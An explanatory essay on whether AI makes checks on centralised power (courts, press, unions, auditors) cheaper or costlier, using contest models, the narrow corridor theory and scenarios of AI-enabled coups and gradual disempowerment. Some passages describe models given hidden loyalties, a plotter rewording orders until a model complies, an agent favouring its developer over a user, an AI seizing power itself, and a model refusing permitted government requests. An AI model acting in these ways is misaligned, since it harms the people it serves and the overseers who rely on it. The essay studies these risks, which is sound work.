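# Does AI make it cheaper or costlier to build counterweights to centralised power?

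## What a counterweight to power is and what it costs

Courts, newspapers, auditors, trade unions and opposition parties limit what rulers, officials and large firms can get away with. Much of their work consists of reading, asking questions and arguing. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a good deal of that work quickly and at low cost, so it might make these bodies stronger, though the people they watch can use it too. An auditor can use a language model, a program that learns to read and write from huge amounts of text, to go through a ministry's contracts, but the ministry can also use one to go through the auditor's emails.

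AI amplifies the abilities of good and bad actors alike, according to The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026). A foreign intelligence service can produce disinformation in a language its staff barely speak, and an election challenger with no money can produce advertisements. That is true, but it doesn't settle which side gains more. If AI makes an auditor twice as productive and the ministry it audits ten times as productive, the auditor has lost ground. The balance depends on what a unit of scrutiny or resistance costs the people who watch, relative to what a unit of control costs the people in charge.

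### Centre and counterweight

The centre here means the person, office, firm or state body whose power somebody wants to check. A counterweight is a body outside the centre's command that can find out what the centre does and make it stop or face consequences. Its watchers are the people and institutions that make it up, such as reporters, judges and unions. Scrutiny means finding out and understanding what the centre does. A sanction is a consequence the centre would rather avoid, such as losing office, money, a lawsuit or the cooperation of people it needs.

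The same institution can hold centralised power in one dispute and act as a counterweight in another. Ibison's *AI and countervailing power in the UK* reports on a workshop that the British charity JRF held in November 2024. JRF had listed eight sources of countervailing power over AI: government and regulators, civil society, universities, organised labour, market competition, media and whistleblowers, investment, and corporate governance. Some participants questioned whether government belonged on the list, since it was failing to be open about its own use of AI. They had a point, but such a government can still act as a counterweight to a technology company by fining it.

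A rival who wants power for himself may look like a counterweight, but he is not one. A general who plots against a president may restrain him while the plot lasts, but if the general wins, the country has a new centre and no more restraint than before. Opposition parties also want office, but they seek it under rules, such as the next election, that will bind them once they have it. A state can set up its own counterweights. It appoints and pays judges, for example, and they still rule against it. Who founded a watcher matters less than whether the centre can dismiss it for an unwelcome finding. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues instead that only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful, so civil society should build the alternative to the AI industry's systems.

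Splitting power into smaller units is a different remedy. Dividing a national police force into forty local ones creates forty small centres of power unless somebody watches them. *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, therefore argues for decentralisation within explicit constitutional limits, rather than hoping that more units will mean more freedom. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems across political regimes, similarly argues that centralised systems suit authoritarian use because they face fewer internal and legal checks, but that fragmented systems carry their own risks.

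Transparency is also not enough if nobody can act on what it reveals. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein argues that oversight by the US Congress significantly affects what agencies do, and that its hearings have force because they carry an implicit threat that Congress may legislate against an agency that doesn't change. Of the systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, city officials formally dismantled only one, SlimmeCheck. They did so after a series of bias audits, and they had the authority to switch the system off.

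By this definition, a free newspaper is a counterweight only when others can act on what it reports. It can find things out and explain them, but it cannot fine or dismiss anyone, so it relies on the voters, judges and advertisers who read it to impose sanctions. Where elections are fake and courts are obedient, the same reporting informs people but does little else.

A competing AI company mostly doesn't qualify as a counterweight. It can hurt the dominant company by taking its customers, but it wants that company's position, and when both profit from the same practice, neither has much reason to expose it. It may still act as a watchdog on a particular issue, for instance by publishing a security flaw in the other company's product.

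It is harder to say whether an auditor counts as a counterweight when the audited firm pays for the audit. The answer also depends on who picks the auditor, who decides what the auditor may look at, who can end the contract, and whether the auditor may publish against the client's wishes. If the client decides all of this, the audit is closer to private advice.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, has sorted today's checks on power into three kinds, building on Nora Ammann's ideas. Formal checks are the law and elections. Checks on hard power exist because capital, armed force and the ability to earn money are spread over many hands. Soft checks are access to information and the fact that truth often convinces people better than lies do. Soft checks mostly provide scrutiny, while formal and hard ones provide sanctions. Hadshar observes that losing one kind makes the others easier to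 destroy. Courts can't punish abuses that nobody can discover, and exposure doesn't restrain a ruler if no court or paymaster can hurt them. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar therefore favoured broad measures that strengthen checks and balances and people's ability to understand what is going on.

### The five costs

Suppose a reporter suspects that a ministry gives hospital contracts to the minister's friends. To find out, she has to get the contracts, the company registers and perhaps a source inside the ministry. To understand what she has, she may need to read thousands of pages and have some idea of what a normal contract looks like. Then somebody has to organise the people who would act on the story, such as the losing bidders, the nurses' union and members of parliament who might vote for an inquiry. Somebody has to impose a sanction, by bringing a case or voting the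 minister out. All of them have to survive retaliation, such as a libel suit, a tax inspection or the dismissal of the source.

Participants at the JRF workshop knew most of these costs from experience. Ibison records complaints that companies hide what data they train on and how they influence government, which makes both hard to investigate. Companies also control the computing power, data and code that academics need for independent analysis. Civil-society groups compete with one another for scarce money, and nobody had found a simple demand that could unite them, as "impose a duty of care" had united the campaigners for Britain's Online Safety Act. Whistleblowers faced aggressive non-disclosure agreements.

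AI lowers some of the five costs more than others. In an invented example, the hospital story might cost 10 to find out, 40 to understand, 20 to organise around, 80 to turn into a sanction and 50 to survive, or 200 in all. If AI cuts the cost of understanding by nine tenths, the total falls by 18 per cent, to 164. That saving may make some borderline cases worth pursuing. But if no court will hear the case, the minister stays in office even if AI has made the story much easier to understand.

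### Who builds counterweights, and who pays

Counterweights sometimes appear without anyone planning them. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith proposed a theory of how this happens in a 1952 chapter on "countervailing power", later reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001). Economists had taught that competitors restrain a firm because its customers can switch to them if it overcharges. By the middle of the century, a few giant firms dominated many American industries and avoided price wars, so this restraint had weakened. Galbraith saw another restraint growing among those who sold to the giants or bought from them. A firm with market power gives its workers, suppliers and customers a reason to defend themselves, and they can also win a share of its monopoly profits.

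Galbraith's clearest case was the American steel industry, where workers still had a seventy-two-hour week in the early 1920s, with a twenty-four-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. He thought the steelworkers' union owed its existence more to the companies' power than to any organiser's talent. The strongest unions generally faced strong corporations, as in cars, steel and rubber, while agriculture had no significant union. California was a partial exception, since large farms there had power over their workers and the workers kept trying to organise.

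Galbraith also named two limits to countervailing power. It requires some minimum capacity to organise, which small house-builders never acquired against the makers of building materials. It also fails during inflation, when sellers have more eager buyers than they can serve and do not have to give way to any of them. This second limit applies well beyond prices, because a union or a retail chain can bargain only while the other side needs its labour or its orders. The gains do not always reach the public either, since in some later economic models stronger retailers raise the prices that shoppers pay. Galbraith admitted in 2001 to having carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme", but he stood by its core in a late introduction to *American Capitalism*, the book the chapter came from.

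Governments have no opposite side of the market to check them, so somebody usually has to design the checks. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress can watch federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing work in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets rules that let citizens and interest groups do the watching. These rules give them access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, and make it easier for them to act together.

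Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* explains why legislators who want re-election will prefer alarms to patrols. Patrols are costly. Alarms direct legislators to matters their constituents care about, let them take credit for the remedy, and leave most of the cost of monitoring to the groups that raise them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that the bureaucracy was in fact highly accountable to Congress.

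This conclusion is too optimistic, because an alarm helps only people who notice the harm and have the means to report it. The legislature itself decides how hard reporting will be. Magazinnik also cites the political scientist Rachel Potter's objection that agencies often move first and shape the procedures that are supposed to bind them. For example, the Affordable Care Act, the American health-insurance law, ran to more than 2,400 pages but did not settle whether patients must pay for contraception, so the Department of Health and Human Services decided that by rule.

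AI affects both methods, since patrolling for problems is largely reading and raising an alarm is largely writing. It could let a small audit office patrol where it used to wait for complaints, but it could also generate more complaints than the office can handle.

### The hopeful argument

Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train and run AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as search, files or a browser.

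Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, compares AI with the printing press in *Building Political Superintelligence*. Print made information cheap; AI makes intelligence cheap, because it can also find the information, analyse it and help people understand it. Put into premises, the hopeful case runs:

1. AI makes reading and reasoning cheap.
2. Scrutiny is mostly reading and reasoning.
3. Watchers get AI about as good as the centre's.
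4. More scrutiny means more restraint.

Therefore AI strengthens counterweights.

Hardly anyone disputes that reading has become cheap. The claim that scrutiny consists mostly of reading has good support where the records are already public. The Daily Economy's *The Second Information Revolution* describes archives that are legally open but that nobody can afford to go through. A model could pick out the excuses departments repeatedly give for awarding contracts without competition, or list the departments that keep missing their reporting deadlines. Hall imagines agents that follow school-board meetings for a citizen and track what representatives do between elections. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, even hopes for a government that becomes both more capable and more accountable. But none of this provides access to records that are withheld, and the premise largely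 leaves out organising and retaliation.

Hall gives reasons to doubt that watchers will have AI as good or as dependable as the centre's. The companies that build the models control the agents that run on them, so an agent told to lodge a complaint against the company that built its model may follow the company's wishes over the citizen's. In one of Hall's experiments, an AI system's recommendations on how to vote on shareholder proposals matched those of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily flipped them. This is a problem for watchers because the centre writes many of the documents their models will read.

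Hall cites Snyder and Strömberg's study of American newspapers as evidence that scrutiny leads to restraint. Where the press covered politics more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less by party, and legislators worked harder. The study is good evidence about places where voters can dismiss a lazy legislator, but much weaker evidence about a central power that nobody can dismiss.

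### The worried argument

The opposing case starts from the same fall in costs:

1. Control gets cheaper as well.
2. The centre needs fewer people who could refuse.
3. The best AI is in few hands.

Therefore the centre gains more than its watchers do.

Economic theory gives some backing to the claim about control. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because the necessary knowledge sits with people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, turn this into a model with a headquarters and two local managers. In it, λ measures how much more a manager's effort yields when headquarters directs all the assets together, and α is the share of that effort's yield which the manager could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership produces more than local ownership whenever

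λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could keep a fifth of the yield alone, central ownership wins only if joint direction multiplies the yield by more than 1.6. Local ownership wins when the manager's local knowledge can't be passed on. AI strengthens the case for central ownership by moving much of that knowledge into databases and models and letting headquarters process far more of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are writing about firms, and they discuss forces that could still favour decentralisation, but they warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power. AI also directly lowers the cost of surveillance, which once required large numbers of informants.

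The second premise is that anyone who runs a very large organisation has to convince its workers that the work is good, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Galbraith's steelworkers had a powerful union because the mills could not run without them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that AI workforces would remove much of the need to persuade workers, and that strikes would lose their power once nobody depended on the strikers' labour.

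*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, contrasts AI with the personal computer. Computers became small and cheap and moved into people's homes, while AI improves with more compute, data and electricity, so it moves into ever larger data centres that few can afford. 80,000 Hours notes that companies also use some models without releasing them. This creates an access gap between the AI the centre can use and the AI its watchers can use.

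Neither Barak nor 80,000 Hours thinks the outcome is fixed. Competition may keep good models in ordinary users' hands, and developers who fall behind may catch up. If a system is too dangerous for general release, its owners could still share it with Congress and auditors. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on policy.

The two arguments have more in common than their advocates tend to admit. Cheaper reasoning makes both scrutiny and control easier, and both effects can arrive in the same year. In *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) expect each side to answer the other's AI with its own, so any advantage is likely to be temporary, while the companies that sell the technology profit either way. The disagreement is over whether watchers will have comparable AI and whether the sanctions they rely on will still be effective.

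### Power over AI and access to it

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, drew up a scorecard of five books and seven articles on AI and democracy for GeekWire in 2026. He noticed that the pessimists argue about who controls AI, while the optimists argue about who gets to use it. Both can be right. Etzioni compares AI to a hydroelectric dam, where a few owners hold the turbines but anyone can plug into the grid. Anyone can use a frontier model for $20 a month, but about half a dozen companies own the models and the data centres that train them. Etzioni leaves open whether power over AI is growing faster than access to it.

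The distinction between owning AI and having access to it helps explain why evidence that persuades one camp often fails to persuade the other. But access partly depends on ownership, because a model's owner can raise the price or cut a customer off. An open-weight model may be weaker, but people can run it on their own hardware, where the company that made it can't do either. Even broad access mostly helps with reading and reasoning. The reporter with a $20 subscription may understand the hospital contracts by evening, but she still needs an editor who will risk the lawsuit and a prosecutor who will bring the case.

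## How falling costs change a contest between unequal sides

An audit office that can read more contracts for the same money may not restrain a ministry any better, because the ministry's costs fall too. Whether this cancels the auditor's gain depends on the kind of contest. In some, the side checking central power succeeds once it has done enough work, however much the other side does, but in others it has to keep up with the other side.

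### The same budgets in three contests

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the centre has a budget of 100, the watchers have 10, and a unit of effort costs either side 1.

The economist Gordon Tullock studied contests in which people spend money to win favours from government. In Tullock's formula, a side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, depends on the ratio between the two efforts. In the simplest version the watchers' success is

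W / (W + C),

where W is the watchers' effort and C is the centre's. The watchers begin with 10 out of 110, or 9.1 per cent. If both sides' costs fall tenfold, the efforts become 100 and 1,000, and the watchers still have 9.1 per cent. If the watchers' cost falls tenfold and the centre's only twofold, they rise to 33 per cent, and in the reverse case they drop to 2 per cent. Only relative cost matters here. A more general version raises both efforts to a power, which makes the larger side's lead count for more or less, but an equal fall in costs still changes nothing.

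Success need not depend on a ratio, as Hirshleifer (1989) pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. Under Tullock's formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent who spends a penny. In real conflicts the side that gives up usually keeps something, because even an unopposed victor has to work to find and carry off all the spoils. Hirshleifer therefore proposed a second formula, in which success depends on the gap between the two efforts:

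1 / (1 + e^(k(C − W))).

The coefficient k sets how much each unit of the gap affects the chance of winning. With k at 0.01, the opening gap of 90 gives the watchers a 29 per cent chance. If the costs of scrutiny and control both fall tenfold, the gap widens to 900 and the watchers' chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. If the cost of scrutiny falls tenfold and the cost of control only twofold, the gap still grows from 90 to 100, and their chance falls slightly, to 27 per cent. With the same twofold fall in the cost of control, the cost of scrutiny would have to fall elevenfold to keep their chance at 29 per cent.

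The collapse to 0.01 per cent assumes that a unit of effort achieves as much after it becomes cheaper as it did before. If ten AI-written legal briefs sway a judge no more than one brief used to, k has in effect fallen tenfold as well, and the watchers are back at 29 per cent.

Other tasks involve a fixed amount of work. Suppose the ministry produces 1,000 records a year and the watchers need one unit of effort to read each. With 10 units, they read 10 records, or 1 per cent. If the effort per record falls a hundredfold, the same 10 units are enough to read all 1,000, however much the centre spends on anything else.

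| Change in costs | Ratio contest | Difference contest | Task with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 29% | 1% |
| Both fall tenfold | 9.1% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Watchers' tenfold, centre's twofold | 33% | 27% | 10% |
| Watchers' twofold, centre's tenfold | 2% | 0.006% | 2% |
| Both fall a hundredfold | 9.1% | practically 0% | 100% |

The ratio formula fits contests for a share of something limited, such as the advertising before a referendum or the comments an agency receives on a draft rule. Hirshleifer expected it to hold in battles on open ground where both sides are fully informed. He expected the difference formula to hold where the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted. Under the difference formula, as in war, a force gains most when it grows from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. This is partly true of strikes.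 A union whose strike fund runs out a week before the company's stocks do has probably lost, and its loss would be no greater if the fund had run out a month earlier.

Reading official records and checking every payment against a register of companies come closest to the task with a ceiling. Most disputes combine several types of task. In a lawsuit, both sides may finish reading the documents, and the outcome then depends on who can afford another appeal.

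AI helps people both attack and defend computer systems, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting shifts in advantage as sometimes unpredictable. Some of these shifts may depend on how much both sides invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that extra investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high. The finite number of flaws in a program would produce this pattern, because a defender who has repaired nearly all of them leaves the attacker little to find.

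A limit on what anyone can achieve in a field also makes a better model less valuable. Near that limit, the leader may have little or no performance advantage, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Once an ordinary model can read a contract without mistakes, a ministry gains nothing by using a stronger one. Unequal access to the strongest models then matters mainly for other tasks.

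### Can the centre produce more records?

One objection to the third example is that the centre writes the records, so it can use AI to add cheap filler and turn the task into a ratio contest. Suppose the centre's cost also falls a hundredfold, to 0.01 per record. If it spends its entire budget on filler, it adds 10,000 records to the 1,000 real ones. Watchers who can't tell them apart now read 1,000 out of 11,000, or 9.1 per cent.

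So the objection is partly right. The watchers have lost most of their gain, but they still read nine times the share they read before AI. To push them back to 1 per cent, the centre would need 99,000 filler records, nearly ten times what its budget can buy. Watchers may also be able to filter the records before reading them, since a program can discard near-duplicates at little cost.

Some records are also hard to pad. A payment, for example, leaves a matching entry in the supplier's accounts, and inventing a payment may be a crime. It is much easier to pad memos, consultation papers and emails.

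Complexity is probably a bigger danger than volume. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, foresee a "legibility arms race" in which citizens and firms use AI to hide from the state behind complex financial structures, synthetic identities and the volume of activity their agents generate, while the state uses AI to uncover what they hide. A ministry could use the same methods against its auditors. Routing a contract through twenty companies makes each record harder to understand, whereas filler only adds to the number of records.

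The centre can also keep fewer records or refuse to release them. Watchers may then read every published page and learn very little. The hundredfold gain is therefore safest where the law requires the centre to keep records in a fixed form and release them.

### Why the weaker side may stop investing

The example held the budgets at 100 and 10, but people decide how much to spend partly based on their chances of winning. Under Hirshleifer's difference formula, one side may give up. In one of his numerical cases, the prize is worth 400 to one player and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The first player spends about 66 and the second spends nothing, because any spending would cost the second player more than it brought in. The second player still has a 6.7 per cent chance of winning. Under the ratio formula, neither side can give up in this way, because the smallest effort takes the whole prize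 from an opponent who spends nothing.

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) builds a contest of this second kind into a theory of how states develop. The players are civil society and the elite that controls the state. State capacity, s, is the ability to tax, administer and enforce. Society's capacity, x, is the ability of ordinary people to organise and act together. Both run from 0 to 1. In each period, the players choose at the same time how much to invest in their own capacity, which wears away at a constant rate δ if they don't invest.

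Investment is dearer for a player who has little capacity to begin with. If society invests an amount i, it pays

- c(i) when x is above a threshold γ;
- c(i) + (γ − x)i when x is at or below γ.

The elite faces the same kind of cost. The surcharge, (γ − x)i, represents the cost of starting from nothing. A state needs trained and supervised tax collectors before it can collect its first excise tax, and people who want to protest nationally need associations before they can mobilise anyone. Once these exist, adding to them is cheaper.

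Then the two sides fight over the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if s is at least x + σ, where σ is a random number that stands for luck. A small addition to capacity is most likely to change the result when the sides are level.

*The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018), an earlier version of the article, simulates the contest with a threshold of 0.35 and a bell-shaped spread of luck. When the sides are level, an extra 0.01 of capacity raises a player's chance of winning by about one percentage point. When the state stands at 0.9 and society at 0.1, the same addition raises society's chance by only a tenth of a point. If the income at stake is 1, that gain is worth 0.001 to society, but the surcharge alone is 0.0025. Society therefore invests nothing, and its capacity wears away to zero.

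The state relaxes as well, since it has no rival to outdo. This gives three stable long-run outcomes:

- In an inclusive state, both capacities rise to 1, because each side keeps investing to match the other.
- In a despotic state, society's capacity falls to 0, and the state's settles somewhere between its threshold and 1.
- In a weak state, the state's capacity falls to 0 and society's settles below 1.

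Where a country starts determines which of them it reaches. In the example above, even if AI cut the ordinary cost of organising to zero, society would not invest, because the surcharge exceeds the gain. Cheaper tools help watchers in a despotic state only if they also reduce the cost of starting from nothing, or if somebody else pays it. In the 2018 version, Acemoglu and Robinson show that a small fall in society's costs leaves a despotic state's capacity unchanged, while a fall in the state's own costs raises it. They add that changes in costs can shift the borders between the three regions, so a country near a border may still move from one to another.

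The three outcomes appear when players care mostly about the near future. If they are patient enough, only the inclusive outcome remains, because a society with no capacity will accept heavy costs for a while to get past the threshold and compete from then on. A foundation or an established union can sometimes do this, but a newspaper that must cover this month's wages can't. This is a reason to think that steady funding matters to counterweights as much as cheap software does.

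### What the history supports

The same pressure can have opposite effects in different countries, and Acemoglu and Robinson use war as their example. Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, wanted a stronger army, and in 1653 he obtained 530,000 thalers over six years from the estates, the assemblies he had to negotiate taxes with. He also won the right to collect the money himself, which let him start building a bureaucracy. He later taxed without the estates' agreement, and by 1659 they had retreated to local issues.

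The Swiss cantons also faced a military threat from the Habsburgs. They had their own assemblies and a tradition of sworn alliances, and the threat drove them to build common institutions that their citizens could still control. In Montenegro, long wars with the Ottomans were not enough to produce a state. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, the clans revolted, and a clan member assassinated him in 1860.

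If AI works like war in this account, it could help a weak government enforce its laws and push a balanced one towards despotism, even if it strengthened both by the same amount. The average effect across countries would then be a poor guide to the effect in any one of them.

The historical cases illustrate the theory better than they test it, because Acemoglu and Robinson chose three that fit, and the starting differences meant to explain the outcomes are hard to measure. To support their most surprising claim, that inclusive states end up with more capacity than despotic ones, they estimate that taxes took about 10 per cent of national income in Switzerland in 1860, against 5 per cent in Prussia. But the recorded Swiss figure, which covers only the central government, is about 1.8 per cent. The rest is an estimate for the cantons, whose nineteenth-century revenues they couldn't find, and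 it relies on the ratio of local to federal taxes in 1965 and 2018. The cantons did levy their own taxes, so the comparison may be right, but it is a rough guess.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score the power of state and society from 0 to 10 between 1789 and 2020. A model first lists a period's events and trends, then assigns the scores. For Britain in 1829–1838, it lists the growth of factory towns and the popular press as developments that strengthened society. Its output also includes the fact that Acemoglu and Robinson treat this period as an example of balanced growth. Scores can't count as independent evidence for a theory if the model that produced them already had access to the theory's verdict on the case.

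The theory also treats the elite as one player, but the effect of AI can depend on whether that elite has a serious rival. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models leaders who can pay to change public opinion. When AI makes persuasion cheaper, a single elite pushes society towards division faster, because a divided public is cheaper to swing again later. If two elites alternate in power, division also helps the rival win the public back, so each may prefer to build a cohesive majority.

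### The narrow corridor and advanced AI

In their 2019 book, Acemoglu and Robinson gave the middle path a better-known name, the narrow corridor. Inside the corridor, the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. The "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates society, lies on one side, and the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to protect anyone's rights, lies on the other.

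Bullock and colleagues ask how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect this balance. They define AGI as a system that matches or outperforms the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They think the corridor is narrow because both sides constantly try to expand and new technology shifts the balance from outside. Industrialisation, for example, brought workers together in factories, which made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted with social insurance and formal collective bargaining.

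AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government that adopts it first could monitor people continuously and punish every minor offence. Many laws work tolerably only because officials overlook small breaches. In 2022, Tesla had to recall driving software that had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal but common. The regulator can see each such offence when software is driving, and Bullock and colleagues think enforcing the law as strictly against human drivers would seem draconian.

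If individuals and private groups adopt AGI faster than governments do, some of them could manipulate elections or coordinate insurgencies. The danger is an "absent Leviathan", a state that can no longer govern. Counterweights would not benefit from this, because a judge's ruling against a minister or a company has little effect if no functioning state enforces it.

This account's weakness is that it puts very different actors on society's side. A newspaper, a criminal gang and a giant technology company are all outside the state, and AI may strengthen one of them without helping the others. If a few companies outgrow the government, the state loses power, but so may everyone who relied on it to regulate those companies. Power would then be centralised in the companies instead, and the groups that act as a check on it would be no stronger.

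The side that gets a tool first does not always gain from it. Bullock and colleagues cite a field evaluation of a fraud-detection model in a tax department. The model flagged firms that inspectors confirmed did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings, so it followed up slowly and inconsistently. Organisations on both sides will probably waste some of what AI offers them. Bullock and colleagues do not estimate which side will waste more, or show which of the two dangers they identify is more likely.

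They propose privacy technology, which would make surveillance more expensive for the state, and AI tools for large public consultations, which would make it cheaper for citizens to be heard. They also want governments to keep human officials alongside AI systems. They suggest that the most important danger within the state may be centralised control. If AGI systems do as they are told, and nobody has deliberately built in ways for many people to share control over them, a very small number of people will end up making the decisions.

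## When rulers no longer need people who can refuse

Courts and newspapers have to be set up and funded. Rulers have also faced a check that nobody had to build, because they could do little without other people's help. An order to arrest the opposition has no effect until clerks prepare the warrants, officers drive to the addresses and guards lock the doors. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or tell a reporter. Workers can strike, and taxpayers can hide their income. Soldiers and officials aren't strictly a counterweight, since the centre commands them, but they restrain it whenever it can't be sure they will obey.

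In March 1920 this check defeated a coup in Germany. Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, and General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin with a brigade of troops, and the elected government fled. The trade unions called a general strike, most senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not hand over money. Kapp gave up after four days. But refusal can also leave an elected government undefended. Before it fled, the government had asked the army's leaders to defend Berlin, and most of them would not let their soldiers fire on other soldiers.

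Several writers argued in 2025 that AI will remove this check by doing the work of people who might object. Some fear that a small group might suddenly seize power, others that people might slowly lose influence without anyone intending it, and others that governments might stop depending on taxes from workers. A good reply to one of these fears may not answer the others.

### Seizing power with few accomplices

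Plotters in a traditional coup need some soldiers to take part and most of the rest to stand aside, and anyone they approach may report them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power without most of these accomplices. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey the leader personally. Somebody inside an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty. A small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a coup or hack other people's computer systems.

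All this assumes that AI will obey orders that staff would refuse, but it doesn't always. In 2025, a commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the government to enable the use, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The supplier could therefore remove the refusals. A government can also replace an official who refuses, but the successor may refuse too, and the dismissal, unlike a change to a model, leaves someone with a grievance who can talk to the press.

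A plotter who controls a model can also try an order on it a thousand times in private, changing the wording until it complies. Asking a colonel whether he would surround parliament is dangerous, because he may report the question.

Even a model that disobeyed as often as people do would restrain its owner less, because its copies tend to all refuse or all comply. Suppose an order has to pass through ten officials, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If ten copies of one model replace them, and all the copies give the same answer, the chance rises to 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real officials aren't independent, since fear can spread through a ministry. But officials still differ from one another more than copies of a program do.

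AI's unpredictability may deter some plotters. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. The reader concluded that such an attempt would make it very easy for the AI to take power for itself. That is a good reason not to try, but it protects the public only if plotters believe it.

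Some of the work is also physical. Kapp needed clerks and bankers, whose jobs are now mostly typing, but he also needed trains to run and armed men in the streets. AI can draft a warrant more easily than it can search a house. In its talks with the US Department of Defense in the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A ruler without dependable armed robots still needs police and soldiers, so part of the old check survives. But selecting and overpaying a few thousand guards is easier than keeping several hundred thousand officials loyal.

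### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to run them. A firm has to offer wages that workers will accept, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work better or for less money, each firm and ministry has a reason to switch, and those that don't fall behind, so the change can happen without anyone plotting it. Refusing to work then gives people less leverage. These losses can reinforce each other, since companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying for laws that suit them, while people who have lost their income find it harder to push back. The paper argues that this could end in an existential catastrophe without any single leap in AI's abilities or openly hostile machines.

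Replacing officials with AI is in one respect harder to resist than a coup, because nobody gives an order that is obviously wrong. A clerk who would refuse to help arrest a judge may see no harm in software that processes pension claims.

But elections can continue throughout, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why voters would let it happen. Pensioners have little labour to withhold, but governments court them because they vote. This suggests that people can lose economic leverage and keep political power as long as the rules that protect their votes hold, though that may be true only while the state still needs most other voters as workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Voters who dislike the direction of change might interrupt that progress.

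The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). AI methods can improve quickly while organisations take decades to use them well. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and many jobs to shift to supervising AI. If they are right, societies have time to adapt, and the people supervising AI can still refuse orders.

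The US military's experience supports only part of this. AI spread quickly there for such a large bureaucracy, but as a tool, and it had not yet replaced the people who could refuse. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By March 2026 it was "deeply embedded" in the military's systems and was supporting the bombing campaign in Iran, according to Washington Post reporting cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. But the military said humans make the final calls, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

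Slow adoption of AI also protects better against gradual disempowerment than against a coup. Plotters need AI to be used well in only a few places, such as the president's office, an intelligence agency and some army units, rather than in the average ministry.

### Income that does not depend on workers

The "intelligence curse" is the idea that AI could remove a government's financial reason to look after its citizens. Most rich states depend on taxes from people who work, so they benefit financially from keeping those people educated, healthy and fairly free. If AI did most of the work, the money would come from whoever owned the chips, robots and power stations, and a government could neglect its citizens without becoming poorer. This could happen without anyone seizing power, even if all the officials involved meant well.

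The name alludes to the "resource curse", the idea that governments that live off oil or minerals serve their citizens badly. Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences. One explanation is that governments with oil money tax little, so citizens demand less of a say. Oil money can also pay for larger security forces.

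Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil countries may have had weak institutions before anyone found oil. They therefore followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800. Countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources.

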